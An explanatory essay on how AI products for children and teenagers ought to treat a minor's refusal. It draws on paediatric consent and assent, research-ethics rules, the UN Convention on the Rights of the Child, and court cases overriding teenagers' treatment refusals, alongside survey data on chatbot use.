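# Children's refusals and AI: when products should honour or override a minor's no

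## What assent, dissent and refusal mean for children

Children and teenagers who use AI products often say no to something the product does. They try to leave a conversation, object to its direction, or ask the product not to tell a parent about it. Doctors and research ethicists developed terms for a child's no long before these products existed, and most of those terms also apply to software.

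Suppose a nine-year-old tells a talking toy "I have to go", and the toy suggests another game. The first question is whether the system recognised a refusal at all. The speech software may have transcribed the words correctly while the language model classified them as small talk. The second is whether the toy should have honoured the refusal by saying goodbye and going quiet. The third is who may override the child if there is some reason to carry on. It could be the manufacturer, a parent who wants ten more minutes of reading practice, or nobody. Fixing a fault in recognition does not settle what the toy should do after a goodbye it classifies correctly. Overriding a refusal, in the strict sense, means recognising it and acting against it anyway. Philosophers call doing so for the child's own good paternalism, and it needs a justification that a missed phrase does not.

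### Consent, assent and dissent

Consent is an authorisation with legal force that a person gives freely and with an understanding of the decision. Minors (people under 18) mostly cannot give it, so a parent or guardian gives parental permission on their behalf. Assent is the minor's own affirmative agreement, which adults seek in terms the minor can follow, usually alongside parental permission. Dissent is a minor's objection, in words or behaviour, whether or not the minor has the capacity to consent. Refusal is the broadest term and covers any act by which a minor declines, stops or withdraws from something, including acts by teenagers who are able to decide for themselves.

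OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site for anaesthetists, describes a 15-year-old who arrives with her mother for surgery on her nasal septum. She is nervous but calm, discusses the plan, and the anaesthetist obtains consent. In the operating room she panics, will not move to the table and says she no longer wants the operation. Her mother's permission still stands, but the girl's assent has turned to dissent. Reasons to proceed include the delay to other patients, the cost of cancelling and the noisy breathing that the surgery would relieve, but proceeding would mean anaesthetising a clear-minded teenager while she refuses. In a survey of paediatric anaesthetists by Lewis and colleagues, which the site summarises, 45% had at some time cancelled a case because an adolescent refused, and on average they thought a refusal should halt a procedure from the age of 12.

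Assent is the least settled of the terms. On a strict reading, a child assents only if she understands the decision about as well as an adult would, which rules out younger children. On a looser reading, what is expected of the child depends on her stage of development. *Pediatric Assent in Clinical Practice* (2024), a review of 29 articles, found wide agreement that assent has moral value but much less agreement on what it is or why it matters. Some of the literature treats assent as a way to learn a child's preferences over a course of care, and some treats it as part of growing up. A designer could borrow either idea. A product that asks what a child wants and then ignores the answer fails if the purpose was to learn her preferences. Even if the purpose was to give her practice in making decisions, she is still likely to notice that her answer made no difference.

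Dissent requires much less understanding than assent. A toddler who twists away from a needle has dissented, even without knowing what the needle is for. In some medical research, such an objection is enough to exclude a child even if the parents have consented. In treatment, however, courts have overruled teenagers who objected and understood the treatment well.

### Capacity and the rule of sevens

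Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, and clinicians usually divide it into four abilities. Suppose a chatbot asks a ten-year-old whether the company may keep her conversations. She has to understand that the company stores what she types and that she has a choice. She has to appreciate that this applies to her own messages, including the one about her best friend. She has to reason by comparing the options and considering what might follow from each. Finally, she has to be able to express a choice.

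Children develop these abilities at different ages. They can express a choice in early childhood. By OpenAnesthesia's rough guide, they begin to reason about options at around 6 to 8, and the memory skills that understanding relies on typically develop between 7 and 12. Appreciation has no clear age range because it depends so much on experience. A three-year-old can appreciate that a hot stove hurts, but children take far longer to appreciate remote or abstract consequences.

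Capacity is specific to each decision, so a ten-year-old who cannot weigh up data retention can still decide that she is tired of a game. Reaching legal age doesn't guarantee capacity either, since an adult with dementia may keep the legal power to consent after losing the ability to understand what the treatment involves. Lawmakers partly recognise this when they let minors consent to some kinds of care and not others. In Ohio, minors can consent to treatment for a venereal disease and, from 14, to a limited number of outpatient mental health sessions, though not to medication; they must be 17 to give blood. The English test for under-16s, Gillick competence, likewise concerns whether the child understands the treatment in question. A product that marks an account "under 18" and derives every permission from that label instead treats the user as having the same capacity for every decision.

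Courts and clinicians still need a starting point, and in parts of American law it is the "rule of sevens". The Tennessee Supreme Court applied the rule in *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987), which concerned a 17-year-old girl who had undergone spinal manipulation. Under the rule, a child below 7 lacks capacity. A child between 7 and 14 is presumed to lack it, though clinicians should seek the child's assent. A child over 14 is presumed to have capacity, even where the law still requires a guardian's consent.

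This presumption is a crude default that evidence about the individual child can displace. Its age boundaries don't closely match any of the four abilities. It has legal force only where courts have adopted it, and most American states still set the age of majority at 18. It is also a rule about who can make a decision, so it doesn't settle how much weight a six-year-old's "stop" should carry. A toymaker who treated it as permission to ignore children under seven would be misusing it.

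A software provider may also not know which age band a user falls in. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, set up ChatGPT accounts registered to adults and told the chatbot that the user was 13. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the chatbot acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version over many days of testing.

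### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) is the nearest thing to a worldwide standard. Every UN member has ratified it except the United States, where many of the largest chatbot providers are based. Three of the convention's articles are directly relevant to refusals.

Article 3 requires the best interests of the child to be "a primary consideration" in actions concerning children, which leaves room for other considerations. Article 21 sets a stronger standard for adoption, where best interests must be *the* paramount consideration. Article 3 lists welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures as bound by this duty, but not companies that sell toys or chatbots.

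Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects parents' right to direct and guide their children, but only in a manner consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". Adults should therefore direct children less as their abilities grow. *General comment No. 12* (2009), by the UN committee of experts that monitors the treaty, describes guidance turning into reminders and advice, and later into an exchange between equals, at no fixed age.

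Article 12 gives any child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and obliges states to give those views due weight according to her age and maturity. This is a right to influence decisions, but not to make them. The Committee rejects any minimum age for the right, tells states to presume that a child can form views rather than make her prove it, and holds that age alone cannot determine how much her views count. That position is in tension with the rule of sevens, but the Committee does not object to all age lines. It welcomes laws that fix an age at which the right to consent to medical treatment passes to the child, provided that adults still give due weight to the views of a younger child who shows capacity. An age line of this kind guarantees older children the right to consent without taking any rights from younger ones.

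The Committee also maintains that articles 3 and 12 are not in tension, because the objective is the child's best interests and hearing the child is the method for achieving it. This is persuasive as an account of procedure, since nobody can properly work out a child's interests without asking her. It helps less when everyone has listened and the child still refuses something that would plainly do her good. The Convention gives her refusal weight in that situation but does not determine whether it should prevail.

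The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies all this to digital services, after a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. A general comment is an authoritative reading of the treaty and does not bind anyone by itself. This one does close the gap in article 3, by asking states to make children's best interests a primary consideration in the design and management of digital services as well as in their regulation. It also turns the general right to be heard into several specific rights to say no:

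- Children should be able to withdraw consent to the processing of their data, and to object to it, unless whoever holds the data can show legitimate, overriding grounds.
- Digital surveillance should not be routine, indiscriminate or secret, and children should have a right to object to it in commercial, educational and care settings.
- Online counselling services should not have to obtain a parent's consent before they help a child.

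The Committee does not include the home among the settings in which a child may object to surveillance. It deals with parents separately and more gently, saying that their monitoring should be proportionate and in keeping with the child's evolving capacities. It warns that careless monitoring may stop a child from reaching a helpline, and that a child may need privacy from a parent who is a danger to them. It is firmer on schools, and says that using educational technology to record what a child does and pass it to parents without the child's knowledge or consent infringes children's rights.

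### What makes a refusal meaningful

The Committee wrote its 2009 comment on the right to be heard mainly with courts, schools and hospitals in mind, but its requirements translate fairly directly into conditions that a child's refusal of an AI product must meet to be meaningful.

The child must know that she can refuse. The Committee asks adults to tell children their options and the possible consequences of each, and calls this information a precondition of a clear decision. If a child has never learned that a toy will stop when asked, the fact that she keeps answering it doesn't mean she has agreed to go on playing.

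A child must also be able to refuse in a way the system detects. For young children, the Committee wants adults to respect body language, facial expressions, play and drawing as well as speech, but a toy with only a microphone picks up almost none of these non-verbal signals. Adding a camera and software that infers emotions would be a questionable remedy, because the 2021 comment lists emotional inference among practices that may interfere with a child's freedom of thought. It seems better to treat crude signals, such as silence, walking off or closing the app, as refusals. Relying on an adult to pass the objection along works badly. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) presents a survey in which 17% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who had used chatbots reported that one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Of those, 33% told a trusted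 adult and 53% did not.

Refusing must not lead to a penalty or further pressure. The Committee uses the word "freely", which it takes to exclude manipulation and undue influence. A product can break this condition without making threats, by taking away a reward when the child leaves or by asking again until she gives in. The pressure is probably greater when the product feels like company, because turning down a friend is harder for a child than closing a calculator. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds described chatting with a chatbot as like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

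Finally, the refusal has to affect what happens. In the simplest case, the product stops. If an adult has good reason to go ahead, the child's no should at least lead that adult to reconsider. The Committee adds that whoever decides must tell the child the outcome and explain how her views counted. She may accept the explanation, insist, or propose something else. A button that records an objection but changes nothing fails this condition, even if it is easy to find.

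Refusal is not a sufficient safeguard. The 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, a joint statement by campaigning organisations from July 2026, argues that companies should have to show their systems are safe for children before selling them, and that the burden of managing the risks should not fall on children and parents. That seems right, because a child should not have to keep refusing requests that a product should not make. But even a safe product will do things that a particular child does not want.

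### What minors refuse, and how many use chatbots

In AI products, minors' refusals have five main objects:

- continuing, as when the nine-year-old has to go;
- a kind of content, such as a sexual turn in a role-play;
- disclosure to others, most often to a parent;
- supervision, including filters, time limits and other controls that an adult or the company has set;
- being subject to the system at all, for instance when a school adopts an AI tutor or a company estimates a user's age from behaviour.

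A single product can prompt different kinds of refusal. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI predicts users' ages partly from when they are active and what they talk about. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, a filter for sensitive content is on by default and the teenager cannot switch it off. A parent who links accounts can set quiet hours and receive notifications in certain high-risk situations. A teenager who objects to the filter is refusing supervision and asking for more content, while one who tells the chatbot to drop a subject wants less content. The two refusals call for different treatment because dropping a subject rarely puts anyone in danger, whereas switching off the filter might.

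Many minors are already in a position to refuse. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot, with use rising from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 77% at 16 and 17. A separate survey of 1,211 children, which the organisation published in October, gave a lower figure for the youngest group. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) puts it at nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. Differences in the questions may explain the gap. On either count, millions of children use chatbots, the most popular of which officially require users to be 13. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reports from the October data that nearly three-quarters have tried one by that age. The British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli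 cites found similar use, at 64% of 9- to 17-year-olds.

Most of this use is ordinary. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to look for information and 54% for help with schoolwork, and that about three in ten used them every day. But in Common Sense Media's March survey, 20% of young users, and 42% of those who used AI daily, expected to find a month without it somewhat or very hard.

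## Medical research: when a child's no must be obeyed

A child's refusal has more force in medical research than in almost any other setting where adults are in charge. Suppose a researcher needs a tube of blood from each of several healthy eight-year-olds to study how the immune system matures. The results may help other children but cannot help the ones who give blood. A mother signs the permission form, but her daughter pulls her arm away when the nurse reaches for it.

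The nurse should stop, and most research rules support her doing so. They differ on why the girl's movement counts, and that difference matters for younger children and for studies that might benefit the child.

### What the rules require

American federal regulations also require assent to be affirmative. Under eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions* (1983), "mere failure to object" is not enough. If the girl had sat silently while the nurse tied the tourniquet, she would not have assented.

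The duty to seek assent comes from a separate section, 46.408, which appears in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Requirements for permission by parents or guardians and for assent by children* (2020). An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, decides whether the children in a study are capable of assenting, given their ages, maturity and psychological state. If they are, researchers must normally ask them. The board can dispense with assent in three situations:

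- the children's capability is so limited that nobody could reasonably consult them;
- the research offers a prospect of direct benefit that is important to the child's health or well-being and available only in the study;
- the regulations would let the board waive an adult's consent to the same research, which, as Brown University's *Children in Research* explains, requires first of all that the risk be no more than minimal.

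The direct-benefit exception cannot apply to the eight-year-old, because the study offers her no direct benefit. If the board has found children her age capable of assent and has not waived the requirement, the blood draw cannot go ahead. But the regulation protects her only through that requirement. Section 46.408 does not mention objections, so a four-year-old whom the board considers too young to consult has no explicit veto, even if she struggles.

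The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) covers trials of medicines and excludes non-interventional studies, so it would apply only if the girl's blood draw were part of a drug trial. Article 32, *Clinical trials on minors*, requires investigators to respect a minor's "explicit wish" to refuse or withdraw at any time. The directive that the regulation replaced required them only to consider that wish. Article 32 makes no exception for trials that might help the child, but it covers only minors who can form an opinion and assess the information about the trial. A girl who pulls her arm away without a word may not have met that standard.

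The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2005), a treaty on biomedical research, permits research on a person who cannot consent only if that person "does not object", whether or not the research might benefit them. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe accepts non-verbal objections and asks researchers to evaluate even infants' attitudes. Where the research has no direct benefit, the person's wish is "always decisive".

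Dutch law forbids research on children under 16 unless it directly benefits them, or unless researchers can do it only with that group and keep the risks and burdens minimal. CCMO, the central committee on medical research in the Netherlands, describes this as a "no, unless" principle. The blood draw could be allowed on the second ground, but the girl's resistance would end it. CCMO's *Code of conduct relating to expressions of objection by minors* (2002) requires the declaration that parents sign to contain information on resistance. CCMO's *Resistance* states that if the child resists during the research, consent for further participation lapses. The mother's signature then no longer authorises her daughter's participation, so nobody has to weigh it against the girl's objection.

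Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's own code for research, physicians should seek assent from people who can give it but cannot consent, and should respect their dissent. The 2024 revision kept that rule. In *Child’s objection to non-beneficial research*, Waligora, Różyńska and Piasecki (2015) observed that the earlier wording could be read literally as protecting only the dissent of children who are able to assent. They call this the capacity-based model and also find it in EU law. Under the distress-based model, which they find in the Council of Europe's protocol, a child only needs to form a preference and communicate it somehow, and finding the procedure unpleasant is a good enough reason to object.

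### Why refusing takes less understanding than agreeing

Waligora and colleagues defend the distress-based model by arguing that giving blood to a study that cannot help you is supererogatory, meaning that it is good to do but not wrong to decline. They imagine a researcher inviting a 31-year-old woman to give a blood sample. She may refuse without reading the information sheet or hearing anything about the study, and the researcher must accept her uninformed refusal. Since researchers accept such refusals from adults, they have no good reason to demand informed ones from children.

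Consent requires more understanding than refusal because it would allow a stranger to put a needle in the girl's arm, and she ought to know what she is allowing. If she refuses, even for a silly reason, she loses nothing medically, and the researcher loses one sample and looks for another volunteer. If the adults override her, she bears the pain and fright for somebody else's benefit, and may trust doctors less the next time she needs one.

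Some philosophers reply that people have an imperfect duty to take part in research, meaning they have some choice about when to act on it. Even if they do, that duty would not by itself require this girl to give blood to this study today. The argument for letting her refuse would fail only if she were obliged to join this particular study, and Waligora and colleagues think such obligations arise only in rare emergencies.

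This reasoning applies outside medical research too. A company that asks to keep a child's voice recordings to improve its speech software is also asking her for a favour, and her no should count even if she does not understand machine learning. The reasoning is much harder to extend to refusals that would leave the child worse off.

### Whether to offer a child the choice

David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, also argues that researchers should honour the "sustained dissent" of all children, including those too young to assent, but he sets a much higher threshold for assent. His *Assent in paediatric research* (2006) gives a separate reason for each requirement. Researchers should seek assent because capable children should make their own decisions, so the requirement covers only children who can understand the study, which most can do by about 14. He bases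 respect for dissent on the need to protect children from harm, which applies at every age.

In an earlier paper, Wendler and Seema Shah argued that researchers should not offer a choice about non-beneficial research to children who cannot yet make it autonomously. They thought a child needed the concept of altruism to make that choice, a condition that several commentators rejected. They would still have researchers explain the study in simple terms and let the child make small decisions, such as which task to do first. Researchers would not ask an eight-year-old whether she wants to join the study, but they would stop if she pulled away. Wendler still largely holds this view. Clinical Research News' *When Kids Can Assent To Trial Participation, It Gets Complicated* (2022) reports that he thinks it is generally a bad idea to ask children to decide about a study they can't understand. If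 researchers do seek a seven-year-old's assent, he thinks they should tell her about any risk of death, because otherwise it is unclear what her assent means.

Kantin (2019), in *Giving Children a Say without Giving Them a Choice*, agrees that these children should not have the choice but thinks waiting for them to object protects them too little. Kantin argues that investigators should also get the child to affirm that she does not object. In the blood-draw case, the nurse would check with the girl before picking up the needle. This seems worthwhile, because a child's silence is weak evidence that she is content. The review *Helping Them Decide* suggests that young children dissent less often than adolescents partly because they may not know they can. Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues (2026), in *Why children's research assent matters*, cite studies in which children reported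 feeling unable to dissent, or did not know they were in a study at all.

Other ethicists would ask for assent much earlier than 14. Waligora, Dranseika and Piasecki (2014), in *Child's assent in research*, propose a threshold at school age, which ethics committees could lower in some situations. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues cite evidence that children aged 5 to 7 can understand key research concepts and express preferences about them.

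Part of this disagreement comes from the unsettled meaning of "assent". Cheah and Parker (2014), in *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings*, found that some guidelines take it to mean acquiescence, while others take it to mean "knowing agreement" or "active agreement". They also ask how anyone can judge a child incompetent to consent yet able to give affirmative agreement. Stricter definitions largely copy adult consent. For example, the 2002 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) expected an assenting child to understand the implications of informed consent.

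Attempts to define assent for children have had to lower the standard. Tait and Geisser (2017), in *Development of a consensus operational definition of child assent for research*, put successive drafts to an expert panel, which removed the expectation that a child's decision be "reasonable" and "rational". Fourteen of the 18 remaining members accepted the final wording. A researcher interviewed in IRB Advisor's *Assent Is Not Consent* says that much of the information that matters for adult consent matters less to many children. An eight-year-old probably cares more about whether the needle will hurt and whether she can stop. Confusion about what counts as assent is less of a problem for recognising dissent, because a child who pulls her arm away is refusing under any definition of assent.

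### When the study might help the child

Suppose instead that the girl has leukaemia, and the blood draw is part of a trial of a promising drug she cannot get elsewhere. Refusing might seriously harm her, and the American direct-benefit exception would allow the trial to proceed without her assent. Brown University's guidance explains the exception by comparing it to treatment, where a parent may choose medical care over a child's objections.

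The philosopher Eric Chwang objects that a direct benefit is not the same as a net benefit. Someone who gains $3 and loses $7 has had a benefit but is still worse off, and a drug that shrinks a tumour can still do more harm than good. Other sections of the regulations partly address this worry by requiring review boards to weigh a study's risks against its benefits, but the boards must do so before anyone knows how well the drug works.

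Wendler would let a board waive assent in such a trial but still have researchers respect the girl's sustained dissent, and her objection would also stand under the Council of Europe's protocol. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues write that researchers must always respect dissent, but later allow that overriding a child's refusal may be justifiable if the study is meant to preserve her cognitive function, since refusing could damage her ability to make decisions later. They add that the more competent and informed the child is, the stronger the reasons to respect her choice.

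In *Ethical concerns when recruiting children with cancer for research*, Swedish staff who recruited these children described parents who wanted a dying child to join a trial for the sake of other children, although the child could expect only side effects. When parent and child disagreed, the staff thought it better not to enrol the child.

### Reading an objection in behaviour

Young children often object without saying so. Svendsen, Moen and colleagues (2015), in *Resistive expressions in preschool children during peripheral vein cannulation in hospitals*, filmed six children aged 3 to 5 in a Norwegian hospital while staff made 14 attempts to place a thin tube in a vein. The tubes were for the children's own care, which gave the staff reasons to persist that the researcher with the blood study does not have. The team described three kinds of resistance:

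- **Protest.** The child holds her position by saying no, looking away on purpose, pushing hands off or crying angrily. She may also simply not answer, which delays the procedure.
- **Escape.** The child panics, twists, hides her limbs in her clothing and cries in fear.
- **Endurance.** The child sits stiff and motionless, stares at a distant point and does not respond to questions or comfort.

One boy kept his hand inside his sleeve and shook his head while a friendly physician repeatedly asked to see it. Later he covered his jacket zip with his hands so his mother could not take the jacket off.

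Endurance is the form of refusal that adults can most easily mistake for cooperation, because a still child needs less restraint and the staff can finish. Svendsen and colleagues still interpreted it as refusal. Going limp calls for the same caution, because a child who suddenly stops fighting may have given up without agreeing to anything. In the study, children tried to escape only after they had already protested and adults had stopped listening and taken hold of them. A study of six children can only suggest a pattern, but it is a reason to act on a child's first turn of the head.

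Older children's refusals can be hard to interpret for other reasons. *Challenges for consent and community engagement*, an account of a trial in Kenyan schools that included malaria testing, describes children who refused the finger prick or ran out of the classroom when the study team arrived. In the older classes, one child's refusal sometimes led others to refuse. Older children who refused often said that their parents had told them not to take part, although those parents had not officially withdrawn. Copying a friend or obeying a parent is hardly independent judgement, but a child's refusal does not need a good reason, so these refusals still count.

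### Telling resistance from fear

When a study cannot help the child, researchers mostly don't need to distinguish real resistance from ordinary fear. A girl who pulls away because needles terrify her is objecting to the needle, and on the distress-based model that is enough for her objection to count. Kantin treats a strong fear of needles as a reason not to enrol a child in a study that draws blood, even if the study poses minimal risk to most children.

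Researchers need to find out whether the study is causing a child's distress. Kantin's test is roughly whether the child would be upset even if she were not taking part. A one-year-old who cries all the time may not be objecting to the procedure when she cries during it. It helps to know how the child usually behaves, and *Assent in research*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, advises researchers working with preschoolers to observe this first. Parents already know it, and Waligora and colleagues consider them the best interpreters in most cases. However, a parent who has signed the form and taken time off work may be inclined to see reluctance as shyness.

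A pause can show whether an objection lasts. *Overcoming hurdles to intervention studies with autistic children with profound communication difficulties* reports that crying, shouting and aggression often passed after a break, a toy, a video, a treat or some praise, and that the child then carried on. A break gives a child time to change her mind, but a treat is harder to defend because it may persuade her to comply while she still objects.

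Sometimes nobody can tell whether a child is refusing. *Going the Extra Mile*, a paper on cystic fibrosis research, acknowledges that most babies and toddlers cry during blood tests, and that it is very difficult to determine whether this withdraws their assent. One partial remedy is to use fewer needles, by taking smaller samples or using tests that the child's doctors are doing anyway. The Dutch committee's code for people with intellectual disabilities, CCMO's *Gedragscode Verzet bij mensen met een verstandelijke handicap* (1999), is firmer. If the people interpreting the behaviour cannot agree whether it is resistance, the research does not go ahead with that person. Expecting resistance beforehand is also a reason to leave the person out. The code was not written for children, but its treatment of doubt suits them well when they would not benefit from the study.

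For the eight-year-old, this means the nurse lets go of her arm and someone asks what is wrong. She may be willing to hold out her arm once she has numbing cream or her mother beside her. If she pulls away again, or if nobody can work out what she wants, the researchers do not take her blood. They should not use Wendler's condition that dissent be "sustained" to justify asking repeatedly, since almost any child asked often enough will stop objecting at some point, if only briefly. Her refusal must not count against her afterwards. The Council of Europe's protocol forbids any discrimination against a person who objects, particularly in their right to medical care.

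## Medical treatment: courts that overrode teenagers' refusals

A teenager who refuses medical treatment may lose a kidney or her life if doctors obey her, whereas a child who objects to a study that cannot help her loses nothing if researchers obey. Judges in England, Canada and the United States have allowed doctors to treat teenagers who refused, including some who plainly understood what they were refusing. These cases are useful outside hospitals because the judges had to explain why they overrode refusals they had heard and often respected.

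### Gillick and the competent child

The leading English case is about girls consenting to treatment rather than refusing it. In December 1980 the government's health department advised doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had daughters under 16, wrote to her local health authority forbidding its staff to prescribe contraception to them without her consent, and went to court when it refused to promise this. Nobody suggested that any of her daughters had asked for contraception. She lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal and lost again in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. According to the NSPCC, a British children's charity, three of the five judges there ruled against her.

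In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985), Lord Fraser thought it "verging on the absurd" to suggest that a 15-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. Lord Scarman set out the test now called Gillick competence, under which a parent's right to decide about treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed". He set a high standard for contraception, requiring the girl to understand the moral and family questions, the emotional impact of pregnancy and of ending one, and the health risks of sex at her age that contraception does not remove. Whether a particular girl understands all this is a question of fact that her age alone does not settle.

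Many people read the decision as giving competent children the final say. Lord Scarman wrote that the parental right "terminates", which would mean that no parent can consent for a competent girl who refuses. Women's Legal Landmarks, in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wishbech Area Health Authority [1986]* (2017), describes the case as widely considered a victory for children's autonomy.

Lord Fraser's speech fits this reading less well. He would let a doctor go ahead without the parents only if the girl understood the advice, the doctor could not persuade her to involve them, she was very likely to have sex anyway, her health would probably suffer without contraception, and her best interests required it. A girl could meet the first condition and fail the last, so understanding was not enough for him. Both judges were also thinking of a patient who wanted treatment her doctor was willing to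 give, so they did not have to decide what should happen if she refused it.

### English refusals after Gillick

In *Re R* in 1991, the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to give antipsychotic medication to a 15-year-old girl who had refused it. She had run away from a children's home and attacked her parents, and was in an adolescent psychiatric unit. She accepted sedatives, but her doctors expected her psychosis to return without the antipsychotics. One Pump Court, the chambers of the barrister who acted for her father, describes her as Gillick competent, but according to the law-report summary of *Re R (A Minor)* (1992), she could make a rational and informed decision only at some times.

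The court could have based its decision on the girl's fluctuating capacity alone. Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, went further and compared consent to a key. A competent child holds one key and her parents hold another, and either will open the door to treatment. The girl's refusal therefore did not remove her parents' power to consent. Another judge, Lord Justice Staughton, remarked that this seemed to differ from what Lord Scarman had said.

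*Re W* (1992) settled that courts could override a teenager's refusal of medical treatment. *Court can order medical treatment for minor* (1992), a law report in The Independent, describes the history of the girl, whom it calls J. Her father died when she was five and her mother when she was eight. She began losing weight at 13, around the time her grandfather died, and developed anorexia nervosa. At 16 she refused to move from her residential unit to a hospital that specialised in eating disorders. The first judge found her able to make an informed decision but authorised the move. While she was appealing, her condition worsened until she risked irreversible damage to her brain and reproductive organs, and the Court of Appeal ordered treatment.

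By then a statute had made the consent of 16- and 17-year-olds to treatment as effective as an adult's. Lord Donaldson held that the statute did not make their refusals binding. A 16-year-old can authorise an operation against her parents' wishes, but if she refuses one, either the court or a parent can authorise it. He also doubted that this girl had chosen freely, because anorexia can destroy the ability to make an informed choice. Lord Justice Balcombe relied less on her illness. He would start with "a strong predilection" to follow a competent teenager's wishes and override them only when refusing would probably lead to death or severe permanent injury. Lord Justice Nolan thought the court had a duty to ensure, as far as it could, that children live to be 18, after which they may do as they wish with their lives.

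Nearly thirty years later, lawyers for two Jehovah's Witnesses argued in *E v Northern Care Alliance NHS Foundation Trust* (2021) that a competent teenager's decision should prevail unless it would probably cause serious harm or death. E, aged 16, needed her appendix out. F, aged 17, had torn his spleen in a motorbike accident. Both accepted medical care but refused blood, and nobody disputed their capacity. *A predilection not a presumption*, a note on the case by the law firm Bevan Brittan, puts E's chance of a severe bleed at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. F's chance of bleeding was below 10%, but if he bled he would probably need surgery and blood within an hour. High Court judges had authorised transfusions for both teenagers if they needed them, but neither did.

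The Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers explain in *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) that the court told judges first to establish the facts, then to decide whether anyone needs to intervene now, and finally to assess the teenager's welfare in the widest sense. In that assessment, the judge balances two "transcendent factors", the preservation of life and personal autonomy. The court rejected any presumption in favour of the teenager's decision. Judges should still have Lord Justice Balcombe's predilection for following the teenager's wishes, but a hospital does not have to overcome it as it would a legal presumption.

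In *Re J (Blood Transfusion)* (2024), Mr Justice Cobb applied the same approach but upheld the teenager's refusal. J was 17 years and 7 months old, an apprentice electrician and a baptised Jehovah's Witness. Because of a blockage, his left kidney supplied only 19% of his total kidney function instead of the normal half. He agreed to keyhole surgery but refused blood, and the hospital asked the court for permission to give it in an emergency. One surgeon told the court that he did not want to watch a child die when he could do something about it. J's own surgeon had performed more than 190 similar operations and could not recall having to transfuse a patient.

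Cobb found J competent and free of his parents' influence. J testified that he would feel "violated" and "tormented" if he were given a transfusion. The judge accepted that even if a transfusion saved J's life, that life would be much reduced, and he refused the hospital's application. The operation went ahead in April 2024 without complications.

It is hard to find a rule that separates J from E. Both faced a very small chance of a bleed that could kill them. J was nearly a year older, and his hearing took place two weeks after the hospital applied, so Cobb had time to hear J, his parents and both surgeons in person. E's judge had to decide on the day of the application. Cobb called his decision "extremely finely balanced", so another judge might well have ruled against J on the same evidence.

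### Mature minors in Canada and the United States

The girl in the Supreme Court of Canada's *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009) was much younger, at 14 years and 10 months, when Crohn's disease caused bleeding in her gut. Her doctor believed the bleeding posed an imminent, serious risk to her health and perhaps her life. She too was a Jehovah's Witness, and she had signed a directive refusing blood some months earlier. Three psychiatrists at the hospital concluded that she had capacity. The child welfare authorities took charge of her and asked a judge to order transfusions. The judge assumed that she had capacity but ordered them anyway, because Manitoba's statute let a court decide according to the best interests of anyone under 16. For teenagers aged 16 or over, the statute presumed that following their own views served their best interests, unless they could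 not understand the decision or its consequences.

Six of the seven Supreme Court judges upheld the statute, but they disagreed about what it meant. Four of them interpreted "best interests" as a sliding scale on which a teenager's views count for more as she matures, and on which a judge looks harder at her maturity as the danger grows. If she proves mature enough, the judge ought to respect her decision, even if she is under 16. They listed what a judge should examine:

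- the treatment's purpose, risks and benefits;
- whether she can understand the relevant information and appreciate the consequences;
- whether her views are stable and reflect her core values;
- whether family, friends or way of life impair her independent judgement;
- whether illness or emotional difficulty affects her decision.

Chief Justice McLachlin and Justice Rothstein thought a judge could order treatment for a girl under 16 even if she had capacity. They considered age a reasonable proxy for independence, because younger teenagers are more exposed to pressure and a court can rarely examine maturity thoroughly in an emergency. Justice Binnie dissented. He thought the state may take over a child's decisions only because children usually lack capacity, so it has no reason to interfere once a child has shown capacity. The psychiatrists had assessed both the girl's capacity and her parents'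 influence, and he would have let her refuse.

American courts apply the mature minor doctrine, which lets minors who show sufficient maturity make their own medical decisions. JURIST's *Connecticut Supreme Court rules 17-year-old cannot refuse chemotherapy* (2015) counts 17 states that use it. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted it in *In re E.G.* (1989), relying partly on the Tennessee decision that applied the rule of sevens. E.G., a 17-year-old with leukaemia, and her mother, both Jehovah's Witnesses, refused blood transfusions for her. Her doctor expected her to die within a month without them. With transfusions and chemotherapy, about 80% of patients went into remission, but only 20 to 25% of patients like her survived long term.

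Her doctor thought she understood the consequences, and a psychiatrist judged her as mature as an 18- to 21-year-old. The trial judge also called her mature but appointed a guardian to consent to transfusions for her. By the time the state's highest court ruled that mature minors may refuse even life-saving treatment, she had received the transfusions and turned 18.

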